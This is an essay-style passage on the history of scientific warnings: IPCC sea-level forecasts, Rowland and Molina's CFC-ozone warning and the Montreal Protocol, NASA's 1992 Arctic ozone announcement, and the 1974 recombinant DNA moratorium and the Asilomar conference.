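Hansen chose sea level as his example because the system has so much inertia. In that year's assessment, the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets because it could not model it, and many journalists reported that the forecast had gone down. In Hansen's alternative illustration, the ice sheets add one centimetre from 2005 to 2015, and the amount doubles every decade. The total is only 15 centimetres by 2045 but about five metres by 2095, and half of that comes in the last ten years. In *Paleoclimate Implications for Human-Made Climate Change* (2011), Hansen noted that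 a linear rise to five metres would require an absurd half-metre in the current decade, which makes the danger easy to dismiss.

The example shows how decades of mild measurements could precede a disaster, but it is not evidence that one is coming. Hansen admitted that he could not prove the doubling time, and so far ice loss has not doubled that quickly. Satellite measurements compiled by IMBIE, an international team, indicate that the ice sheets added about one millimetre a year to sea level between 2016 and 2020, about the same as Hansen's starting rate. In 2021 the IPCC projected a likely sea level rise of up to about one metre by 2100 under very high emissions, but said it could not rule out two metres. Hansen was right that the 2007 figures left out the most dangerous part of the problem, but his own estimate now looks too high.

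Arguments from reticence are also weak because outsiders cannot check what scientists believe in private, so anyone with an unpopular claim can say that colleagues secretly agree. Kerr's interviews at Amherst are unusually good evidence because the participants themselves told a reporter what they thought. A better test is to compare old forecasts with what happened.

### Do climate scientists err on the side of least drama?

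In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) made that comparison by collecting earlier reviews of IPCC forecasts. They concluded that scientists tend to make estimates that are too mild, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". Oreskes is one of the historians who had criticised *Changing Climate*.

Their best evidence was the rise in sea level. In 2001 the IPCC had projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but satellites measured 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Summer sea ice in the Arctic also shrank faster than any model in the 2007 assessment had simulated. None of the IPCC's projections included the carbon that thawing permafrost could release, although frozen soils hold more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

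Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists who had worked on the assessments. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, thought that IPCC authors' best guesses were sometimes worse than the figures they published. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who had contributed to two IPCC reports, thought that later authors had grown more cautious after industry vilified Ben Santer, who led a chapter of the 1995 report. Brysse and colleagues also cite conservative newspapers' attacks on NASA over its 1992 announcement of a possible Arctic ozone hole. But they doubted that outside pressure fully explained scientists' caution. They pointed to geologists who resisted the idea that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, even though no industry had a stake in the answer. In their view, scientists prize restraint and distrust anything that provokes emotion, so they demand more evidence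 for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one. Scientists who do this are making a choice about inductive risk out of habit, without weighing the consequences of each possible mistake.

Their article contains counterexamples. The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, projected too much warming, and its middle estimate for sea level was also too high. Later temperature forecasts were about right. On hurricanes, the 2007 report went slightly further than a group of ten specialists did in 2010, and the IPCC later weakened its statement that humans had contributed to stronger storms. The evidence for underestimation is also weaker than the number of reviews suggests, because several drew on the same few years of sea level and temperature data.

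Later comparisons support a narrower version of the claim. Of the 17 temperature projections that Hausfather and colleagues examined, ten matched the observations as published and 14 did so after correction for actual emissions. The projections did not consistently underestimate warming. In a 2025 study, Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues checked the IPCC's sea-level projections from the mid-1990s. The IPCC had projected a rise of about 8 centimetres over thirty years, and the sea rose about 9. It had underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, but other errors offset much of the difference.

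Scientists have thus forecast temperature without much bias but have repeatedly underestimated ice loss. The 2007 assessment suggests one reason. Scientists considered presenting its sea-level figures as a probable lower bound, because they could not calculate how fast the ice might flow. The assessment instead published a range that assumed the flow would hardly change, and explained the omission in the text. Many readers saw only the range, which included almost nothing for the danger of faster ice flow.

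## Ozone depletion: two chemists call for a ban

In 1974, F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, called for an end to releases of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), although they had no measurements showing harm. Their evidence was a chain of chemical reactions, worked out mostly from published laboratory data, whereas James Hansen could point to a century of temperature records when he testified in 1988. Rowland and Molina were right about the chemistry, but they did not foresee where the worst damage would appear.

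### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, 15 to 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that chemists invented in 1928 for refrigerators. They don't burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing, so manufacturers later put them in spray cans as well.

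The atmosphere usually gets rid of a gas in one of three ways, as Rowland and Molina (2001) explained in a joint lecture, *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle*. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases, rain washes out soluble ones, and oxidising chemicals attack many of the rest. CFCs are colourless, hardly dissolve in water and resist oxidation. They therefore drift about for decades until they reach the middle of the stratosphere, above much of the ozone. There they meet ultraviolet light with wavelengths below 220 nanometres, which has enough energy to knock off a chlorine atom:

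CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → CCl₂F + Cl

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and then gives it up to a loose oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together these two steps turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen and leave the chlorine atom free to react again. According to a magazine profile of Rowland that UC Irvine republished, each CFC molecule destroys 100,000 ozone molecules. This is how chlorine at a few parts per billion can control ozone at a few parts per million. The chain pauses when chlorine combines with other gases to form hydrogen chloride or chlorine nitrate, neither of which attacks ozone. Much of the later dispute was about how much chlorine these two compounds hold, and for how long.

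Rowland and Molina calculated that the two main CFCs would last an average of about 50 and 100 years. If factories release a constant amount each year, a gas with average lifetime τ reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of its eventual level after t years. For a lifetime of 100 years, the fraction is only 18% after 20 years, so most of the damage from steady production is still to come. If the factories then close, 61% of the gas remains 50 years later. If a government had waited to see a large ozone loss before acting, the loss would have lasted for generations.

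### Nine months from discovery to press conference

At a meeting in Fort Lauderdale in January 1972, Rowland learned that the British scientist James Lovelock had found CCl₃F in the air of both hemispheres, and he began to wonder what became of it. When Molina arrived at Irvine in October 1973, Rowland offered him several projects, and Molina picked that question. By early December they had worked out the chain reaction. They spent three days redoing every calculation and found no error. Rowland told his wife that the work was going very well, "but it may mean the end of the world."

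Neither Rowland nor Molina was an atmospheric scientist, and Rowland worried that a specialist would know some basic fact that disproved their idea. Around the turn of the year they took it to Harold Johnston at Berkeley, who had shown that nitrogen oxides from supersonic aircraft could destroy ozone in a similar chain. They learned that Ralph Cicerone and Richard Stolarski, at the University of Michigan, had already worked out the chlorine chain while thinking about volcanoes and the space shuttle, but had not connected it with CFCs. Cicerone's calculations agreed with Rowland and Molina's. Within weeks, and with little effort, the two chemists had independent support for the chlorine chain, the step that made CFCs a threat and not just a curiosity.

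Rowland and Molina sent a short paper to *Nature* in late January 1974. Rowland recalled that they could not take a global threat of this kind straight to the newspapers "and have it come out believable", so they wanted it in a recognised journal first. *Nature* took five months to publish it. According to the profile, the editors struggled to find anyone who could judge both the chemistry and the meteorology, then mislaid the paper when the assistant editor in charge of it went on a skiing holiday and never came back. The paper appeared on 28 June, after Rowland telephoned, and hardly anyone noticed. In hindsight, this did not surprise Molina, because the gas, the layer it destroyed and the rays that layer blocked were all invisible.

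In July, Rowland and Cicerone discussed whether to approach companies and the government, but neither knew how to begin. Rowland and Molina spent July and August writing a 150-page report for the Atomic Energy Commission, which funded the research but had not asked for a report. Rowland (1987) explained that referees would have held up a journal article of that length. The two men took five copies to the American Chemical Society's meeting in September, where the society organised a press conference. They told reporters that people should stop releasing CFCs, and the story ran across the country. About 250 more copies went out over the next few weeks. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a magazine article sceptical of the alarm, reports that they forecast a loss of 7–13% of stratospheric ozone over the next hundred years.

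Molina said the two chemists went to the press because that was the way to get regulators' attention. They believed they had found a danger to the environment, and decided that publishing a paper wasn't enough because nobody else was going to press for action. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Molina called going public a risk, because the evidence was much thinner than it later became and their peers might suspect them of seeking publicity.

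The response suggests that he was right about the press. By late October the National Academy of Sciences had hastily convened a panel to judge how urgent the problem was, and in December a House subcommittee held hearings. *Nature* had printed the same basic chemistry nearly three months before the press conference, but that had prompted neither the panel nor the hearings. Rowland was one of the panel's five members, so it was not a fully independent check on his claim. In 1975 a committee drawn from 14 federal agencies put the burden of proof on the defenders of CFCs, concluding that regulation would probably be necessary unless the Academy's full study found a reason to think otherwise.

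### What a ban would cost, and what the warning cost Rowland

Manufacturers produced about $2 billion worth of CFCs in 1974, and the industry estimated that $200 billion of business depended on them. (The profile of Rowland puts CFC manufacturing at $9 billion a year, without explaining the figure.) Most of that $200 billion involved refrigeration, air conditioning and similar uses with no ready substitute. But products sold in spray cans could use a finger pump, a roll-on applicator or a hydrocarbon propellant instead. American spray cans alone accounted for roughly a third of the world's CFC use, since the United States used about half of the world's CFCs and put about two-thirds of its share into aerosols.

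Under the threshold rule, F/(F + B), a ban on CFC spray cans therefore required much weaker evidence than a ban on CFC refrigerators. Rowland and Molina objected to all CFC releases, but governments could start with spray cans, the third of releases that was cheap to eliminate.

DuPont, the largest producer, called the theory unproven and promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they were a danger to health. Because the gases last a century, this promise left the company free to wait until the damage was well advanced. According to the profile, manufacturers sent teams of scientists to heckle Rowland at conferences, and the aerosol industry accused him of being a KGB agent out to damage capitalism.

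Academic colleagues may have hurt Rowland more. Invitations to lecture at other universities dwindled for over a decade, and chemists in the department he had founded grumbled about his behaviour. Brooks (2012) adds in *Sherwood Rowland* that industry groups did not invite him to speak for twelve years. Lovelock, whose measurements had started the inquiry, thought the two chemists were behaving like missionaries and asked for a "bit of British caution". Cicerone saw an unwritten rule that a scientist who goes public and turns out to be wrong will be discredited for good. Rowland was already a full professor when he went public, and he kept his post. He shared a major environmental prize with Molina and Johnston in 1983 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Paul Crutzen in 1995. A younger scientist without a permanent job would have had less protection during the twenty years before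 the Nobel.

### The correction of 1976

The first serious scientific problem came from the two men who had given the warning. They had assumed that chlorine nitrate, which forms when chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets nitrogen dioxide, would be too scarce to matter:

ClO + NO₂ → ClONO₂

Early in 1976 Rowland and Molina made chlorine nitrate in the laboratory and found that it could last long enough to build up in the stratosphere. Chlorine held in this form does not destroy ozone, so their forecast of ozone loss was too high. The National Academy of Sciences had its report almost ready for April and had to delay it about six months while modellers redid their calculations.

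Accounts of this episode differ. Brooks says that defenders of CFCs had raised the idea first, and that Rowland announced a 20–30% cut in his estimates without checking it thoroughly or submitting it for review. The *Observer* reported that the aerosol scare might be over. Two months later Rowland found a mistake in the calculation. Cicerone, Molina and Blake (2012), in an obituary of Rowland in *Science*, say that Rowland and Molina discovered the complication themselves. They blame the confusion on a poorly known reaction rate and unsuitable mathematics in some models, and say that both were corrected within months. They consider it extremely important that the correction came from Rowland and Molina rather than a critic.

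Cicerone and Molina were Rowland's friends and allies, but they have the stronger argument on the main point. The Academy was about to publish conclusions based on incomplete chemistry, and Rowland and Molina had to tell it so. Brooks's criticism applies to the percentage, since Rowland could have reported the missing reaction at once and left other groups to calculate its effect before anyone announced a figure. Even so, he handled his mistake better than Hansen handled his drought remark. Rowland's correction gave his opponents several months of good headlines, but it also made it hard to portray him as hiding inconvenient results.

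The Academy released two reports on 13 September 1976. In one, its panel on atmospheric chemistry supported the theory. In the other, the parent committee advised the government to postpone regulation for up to two years while research continued. The next day, the *New York Times* reported that the Academy had recommended a curb on aerosols, while the *Washington Post* ran the headline "Aerosol Ban Opposed by Science Unit". Even so, Rowland was relieved that the warning now came from the Academy as well as from what he called "a couple of crackpots".

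A short calculation shows why the Academy could reasonably ask for two years. At a constant rate of release, each year adds 1–2% of the level the gases eventually reach. If the eventual ozone loss is 7.5%, a year's delay adds only about a tenth of a percentage point, though that loss lasts for decades. This assumes that production doesn't grow and that ozone loss rises in proportion to chlorine. The second assumption later turned out to be badly wrong over Antarctica.

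### Estimates that rose and then fell

The Academy revised its forecast three times over the next eight years. The forecast was of the eventual worldwide loss of ozone if CFC releases continued. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported the first revision, which more than doubled the expected loss.

| Academy report | Eventual ozone loss |
| --- | --- |
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
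| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimate rose in 1979 largely because chemists had found that one important reaction went about forty times faster than they had thought. It then fell as they measured other reactions more accurately. The Los Angeles Times (1986) counted 192 chemical reactions in the system, plus 48 that light sets off, and called it sheer coincidence that most recent corrections had lowered the forecast. Modellers had also begun to include rising carbon dioxide and methane, which partly offset the chlorine's effect. By 1984 some calculations allowed for a possible small increase in total ozone. The Academy's 1982 report had "Stratospheric Ozone Reduction" in its title, and its 1984 report replaced "Reduction" with "Changes".

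The estimates of ozone depletion rose from 7.5% to 16.5% and then fell to about 3% within eight years, so they could easily change again. A British government report published around the time of the 1979 estimate argued that scientists understood ozone depletion too poorly for such numbers to mean much. That criticism was fair, but it applied equally to the reassuring estimates that came later.

Rowland had already suggested a reaction that could change the forecast again. Asked at a meeting in 1975 what could make the problem worse, he said that hydrogen chloride might react with chlorine nitrate, which would release their chlorine in an active form. His group tested this in 1976 and found that the gases reacted within five minutes, but could not tell whether the reaction was fast enough to matter. In 1984, using better equipment, his colleague Haruo Sato found that the chlorine nitrate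 disappeared within one second. When modellers at the Livermore laboratory added the reaction to their calculations, the forecast ozone loss rose from 4% to 32%. But nobody had evidence that the reaction took place in the real stratosphere.

### The view from 1983

By 1983, someone who had decided in 1974 to wait and see could have made a good case that the warning was a false alarm. The Academy's latest estimate was well under half of its previous one and still falling. By 1984 the official forecast of ozone loss was 2–4%, compared with 7–13% originally. Statisticians had searched the ozone records for a decline since 1974, and each time they had found no evidence of one. The warning's only visible result was the minor inconvenience to American consumers of giving up CFC sprays. In the early 1980s a member of President Reagan's cabinet joked about the aerosol danger as something discredited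 scientists had once believed in.

But this case rested on weak evidence, because a record without a detectable decline was close to what the theory predicted for 1983. The 1979 report had projected that half of the 16.5% loss would occur within thirty years, which implies roughly one percentage point in the first four. Suppose that a statistician would miss a loss that small 80% of the time, and would correctly report no loss 97% of the time if there was none. An observer who had thought the theory 70% likely to be right should then have lowered that figure only to about 66% after seeing no decline.

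The mechanism was a better guide. By then balloon instruments had shown that CFCs thinned out with height in the stratosphere much as Rowland and Molina had calculated, and had found chlorine monoxide there, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone. These measurements did not establish how much ozone would be lost, but they ruled out the simplest way for the warning to be false, which was that CFCs never reached the ozone layer or did nothing there. *Model Predictions*, a chapter of the 1985 international assessment, still ranked CFCs and related compounds as the principal threat to the ozone layer.

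A careful observer in 1983 would therefore have said that the danger was real but probably smaller than first stated, and that its size was very uncertain. That judgment would have been far too optimistic, because ozone over Antarctica was already disappearing.

### The hole over Antarctica

Joseph Farman's team from the British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley Bay in Antarctica since 1957. In the early 1980s they saw their readings fall each October, during the southern spring. They suspected their instrument at first, partly because a NASA satellite was measuring the same region and they had heard of nothing unusual. The satellite had recorded the low values, but NASA's software flagged them as possible errors and set them aside for checking, which Rowland considered a sensible precaution. Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published their results in *Nature* in May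 1985 and suggested that CFCs were responsible. By 1987 springtime losses had reached 50% over about six million square miles.

No model had predicted anything like it, because the models mostly included reactions between gases and left out reactions on surfaces. In the Antarctic winter the stratosphere cools to about −85°C, and what little water it contains freezes into thin clouds. On the surface of the cloud particles, the reaction Rowland had worried about since 1975 runs quickly:

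HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine molecules (Cl₂) into atoms, which attack the ozone. The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the ice, so less nitrogen dioxide is left to turn the chlorine back into chlorine nitrate. Molina and his wife Luisa also showed that pairs of ClO molecules can join and then release their chlorine in sunlight. This lets the chain reaction run without free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at that height. Chlorine nitrate was thus essential to the worst damage anyone had found, although in 1976 it had seemed to reduce the danger.

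Some meteorologists thought shifting winds could explain the hole, and one told the *Atlantic Monthly* that colleagues who blamed CFCs had lost their objectivity. In 1987, NASA settled the matter by flying a research aircraft from southern Chile into the cold air over Antarctica. On 23 August, its instruments measured abundant chlorine monoxide and nearly normal ozone. By 16 September, the chlorine monoxide was still there, but two-thirds of the ozone was gone.

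### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest* records that American agencies proposed a phase-out of CFC aerosols in October 1976, a month after the Academy had advised them to wait, and that the ban took effect in October 1978. Canada and the Scandinavian countries took similar steps, but most other countries did not. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency announced a plan to freeze all CFC production at the 1979 level, but the Reagan administration let it lapse. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the early 1980s growth in the world market had more than offset the drop in aerosol use.

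In March 1985, two months before Farman's paper, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which set up a framework for protecting the ozone layer but required no cuts in CFC production. On 16 September 1987, the day of the decisive flight over Antarctica, delegates in Montreal adopted a protocol to halve production by the end of the century. They acted before scientists had firmly established the cause of the hole. In March 1988, a panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that CFCs were causing the hole, and that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere in winter. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making the gases. Later amendments required a full phase-out, which rich countries completed by 1996.

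Brooks concludes from this history that science is not enough, and that people who want action need a disaster. The hole certainly sped things up, and governments probably would not have agreed to a complete phase-out so soon without it. But the early warning helped in ways that the hole could not. Farman's team could suggest a cause at once because others had spent eleven years studying chlorine chemistry. Negotiators already had a convention to build on, and the aerosol ban had shown that manufacturers could find substitutes. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had relied on forecasts of gradual worldwide ozone loss, because nobody had yet explained the hole. Without the 1974 warning, scientists in 1985 would have started with an unexplained hole in the ozone layer and a growing industry that nobody suspected.

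To estimate how much damage the treaty prevented, Paul Newman, then at NASA, and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, published in 2009, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and summer sunlight in cities such as Washington could burn fair skin in about five minutes. This is an upper estimate of the damage prevented, because governments would surely have acted at some point as sunburn worsened over eighty years. The model's chemistry is much better tested than what Rowland and Molina had in 1974, since it reproduces the ozone hole that formed.

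Recovery is slow because the gases are long-lived. By November 2026 the treaty's parties had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that the level of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by only about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. In their 2022 assessment, WMO and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

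A single year is a poor measure of progress, because the weather varies so much. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. The US weather and ocean agency, NOAA (2026), attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around the pole and said that recovery was still on track for later this century. Newman estimated that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with chlorine at its 2000 peak.

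A gap in the treaty may delay recovery. It exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that emissions are far higher than that. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports their figures: about 3.6% escapes, and this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. At current rates the leaks would set back recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. (This date comes from a stricter measure of recovery than the 2040 in the UN assessment.)

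### NASA's Arctic announcement of 1992

In January 1992, NASA scientists flying over the Arctic found very high levels of chlorine monoxide, like those that had preceded the ozone loss over Antarctica. On 3 February the agency announced that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. Within days, before anyone knew whether a hole would form, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out of CFCs, and President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline up from 2000 to the end of 1995.

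The hole did not appear. As Brysse and colleagues explain, the late winter was warmer than expected, so the icy clouds that release active chlorine did not form and ozone fell less than NASA had feared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA staff of creating a panic because of their environmentalist ideology. The *Wall Street Journal* called the affair "another blow to the credibility of the space agency", and a government scientist outside NASA implied that it was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another such press release "until we have a complete story to tell".

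NASA's chemistry was as sound as Rowland and Molina's, but its announcement was easier to discredit. NASA named a place and a season, so anyone could declare it wrong within three months, and the outcome depended on weather that nobody could forecast that far ahead. The agency also gained little by hurrying, because the chlorine was already in the stratosphere and no decision in February could have protected ozone that spring. NASA could have announced the chlorine measurement, which proved correct and was enough to justify a faster phase-out, and explained that a hole would form only if the cold lasted. By April it would have known whether one had formed.

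Still, scientists should not have to wait for a complete account before warning the public. Rowland and Molina would have had to keep quiet until about 1987, when the hole was already as large as a continent. The danger to the Arctic was real, too. In the spring of 2011, after an unusually long cold spell in the stratosphere, the Arctic lost as much ozone as the Antarctic does in some years. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated that the loss that spring would have been much greater without the Montreal Protocol.

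## Recombinant DNA: the 1974 moratorium letter and Asilomar

In July 1974, two months before Rowland and Molina told reporters about spray cans, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, including some they wanted to do themselves. The experiments used recombinant DNA, made by joining genes from different organisms. The biologists feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease, though they had no evidence that this had ever happened. Scientists agreed to the temporary halt, called a moratorium, and the feared harm never appeared.

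Chemists could study CFCs for another year without adding to the danger, but some of the experiments that would show whether recombinant DNA was dangerous might themselves create the danger. However, the biologists controlled the work that worried them, so they could stop without waiting for a government.

### From one laboratory to the Academy

To copy a gene, a biologist cuts open a plasmid (a small ring of DNA found in bacteria), inserts the gene and puts the ring into a bacterium, which copies the gene every time it divides. Biologists usually used *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A gene for antibiotic resistance might therefore pass from a laboratory strain to a dangerous one. Bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might settle in people's intestines and give them cancer.

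In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz hoped to copy the virus's genes in *E. coli*. She described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and on 28 June the instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (quoted in Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Donald Fredrickson was involved in the later stages as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research.

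At first Berg saw no real danger, according to Yi's history *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). He consulted other scientists, including virologists at NIH, and by the winter he had decided not to put the hybrid DNA into bacteria. Mertz had already told him that she would not continue with the project. One telephone call and a few months of private conversation had stopped the experiment, but the decision applied only to Berg's laboratory.

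That summer, Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at NIH, was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and now ran Cold Spring Harbor, listed ways to force Lewis to hand over the viruses. Lewis sent the samples a month later, but NIH eventually adopted the written safety agreements he wanted.

In January 1973, Berg gathered about 100 biologists at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss tumour viruses. The organisers did not invite the press. The participants found no evidence that any of the viruses had caused cancer in people. Some objected to the cost of safety measures, and Francis Black of Yale said that the deaths of "five or ten people" might be justified by the lives that cancer research would save. Berg then had his own staff tested. All of them had antibodies to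 SV40, so they had been exposed to the virus, but none had fallen ill.

By then the technique had become much easier. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis found that the enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA to leave "sticky" ends, which join readily to any other DNA cut the same way. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used the enzyme to combine two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and the new plasmid multiplied in *E. coli*. Cohen wanted to keep the result quiet until they published it, but Boyer described it in June 1973 at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal meeting of specialists in New Hampshire.

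Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study committee and agreed to publish their request. Singer and Söll wrote in a draft that certain hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous" to laboratory workers and the public. Berg thought this too strong because nobody knew whether the molecules were hazardous. In the version that *Science* printed in September, Singer and Söll (1973) wrote that the molecules "may prove hazardous".

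### The letter of July 1974

Singer suggested to the Academy that Berg head the committee. By then, private restraint was no longer working. Scientists were telephoning Berg to ask for materials, often for what he called "some kind of horror experiment". Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine history of the affair, reports that when he asked the callers about the risks, he found they had not considered them. One of Berg's own students, John Morrow, had secretly worked with Cohen and Boyer to copy frog genes in bacteria.

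On 17 April 1974 Berg and six colleagues met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. Four others, including Cohen and Boyer, later added their names to the group's letter. The Academy released it at a press conference on 18 July, and *Science* printed it eight days later.

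In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. They advised caution, but not a halt, in joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

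The signatories acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. They asked only for a pause of some months on two types of experiment, which weaker evidence could justify because it was much less than Rowland and Molina asked for.

The letter drew criticism from both sides. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, wished the signatories had written "less pompously", partly because *Nature* had dropped a word from the letter, which made it seem to ban his own long-standing research. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, worried that the debate would alarm the public needlessly and lead to restrictions on all research. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama wanted tighter limits and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum explaining why.

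Scientists everywhere nevertheless observed the moratorium, as Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy*. Berg and Singer had good reason to remember it kindly, but no historian cited here reports a breach. The field was also small, its members depended on one another for enzymes and plasmids, and most of those in the United States depended on NIH money.

### Four days at Asilomar

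The international meeting opened at Asilomar on 24 February 1975. Berg made the final choice of the roughly 150 scientists, about 90 of them American. The organisers also admitted sixteen journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the conference ended. The biologists could argue freely for four days, but they knew that the public would soon read about their discussions.

A working group on plasmids proposed elaborate controls. Anderson asked which of its members had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, and they had to admit they had too little experience. Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the group's restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. The group on animal viruses thought most of its experiments could proceed under existing rules for tumour viruses. Lewis alone dissented, and wanted the experiments to wait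 for bacteria or viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained who might be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill. Berg later said the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers worked through the night on a statement, and just before noon the next day Berg called for a show of hands. Only four or five people voted against it, among them Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen protested that he could not approve a text without seeing its final wording. The new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the vote.

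### Matching containment to risk

The expected harm from an experiment can be written as a product:

e × s × d × L

In 1975 nobody could measure the chance that an altered organism would cause disease if it escaped and spread. But airlocks and filters could make escape less likely, and biologists could make survival and spread less likely by using bacteria that die outside the laboratory, an approach that Sydney Brenner of Cambridge, England, promoted at the Asilomar conference. The conference statement required lower chances of escape and spread for experiments in which the organism might be likely to cause disease or the harm might be large.

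*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and a class of experiments that nobody should do yet.

| Level | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Also safety cabinets, restricted access, no pipetting by mouth |
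| Moderate | Putting genes from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Also gloves, air pressure that keeps leaks inside, weakened bacteria |
| High | Work that could produce a severe disease | Also airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste |
| Deferred | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes | None judged adequate |

A day after Lewis dissented, his working group unanimously endorsed both physical barriers and weakened organisms. The final statement largely adopted his position, allowing most work with animal virus genes only in weakened hosts and at moderate containment. The containment levels were educated guesses, and Berg and colleagues wrote that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They expected others to tighten or loosen the rules as evidence came in.

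The guidelines NIH issued on 23 June 1976 set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three grades of biological containment. At the middle grade, on average one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. A dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so a one-millilitre spill would leave about ten survivors, and a ten-litre spill about 100,000. That is why the guidelines combined weakened bacteria with physical barriers, and why the Asilomar statement had deferred work with cultures above ten litres if they could make harmful products.

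### What the conference left out

David Baltimore of MIT, one of the organisers, told the opening session that the conference would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of people. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and about who controls research, but did not. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter saying that biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own. The conference never formally discussed the letter, but Alexander Capron, one of the invited lawyers, made much the same point when he told participants that weighing the risks against the benefits was "a social decision".

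Berg and Singer replied twenty years later that they had left out ethics on purpose, because time was short and human genetic engineering was still speculative. That is a fair reason to keep ethics off a four-day agenda on laboratory safety, but it does not explain why people living near the laboratories had no say in how much risk they should bear.

### Cambridge holds its own inquiry

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon demanded a say. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory there, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, a longtime opponent of the university, asked in the press whether its scientists might make a monster. The city council held its first hearing on the day NIH issued its guidelines. Singer and researchers from Harvard and MIT defended the work before an overflowing room until one in the morning. At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a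 three-month pause on experiments at containment levels P3 and P4, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council also set up a review board of residents.

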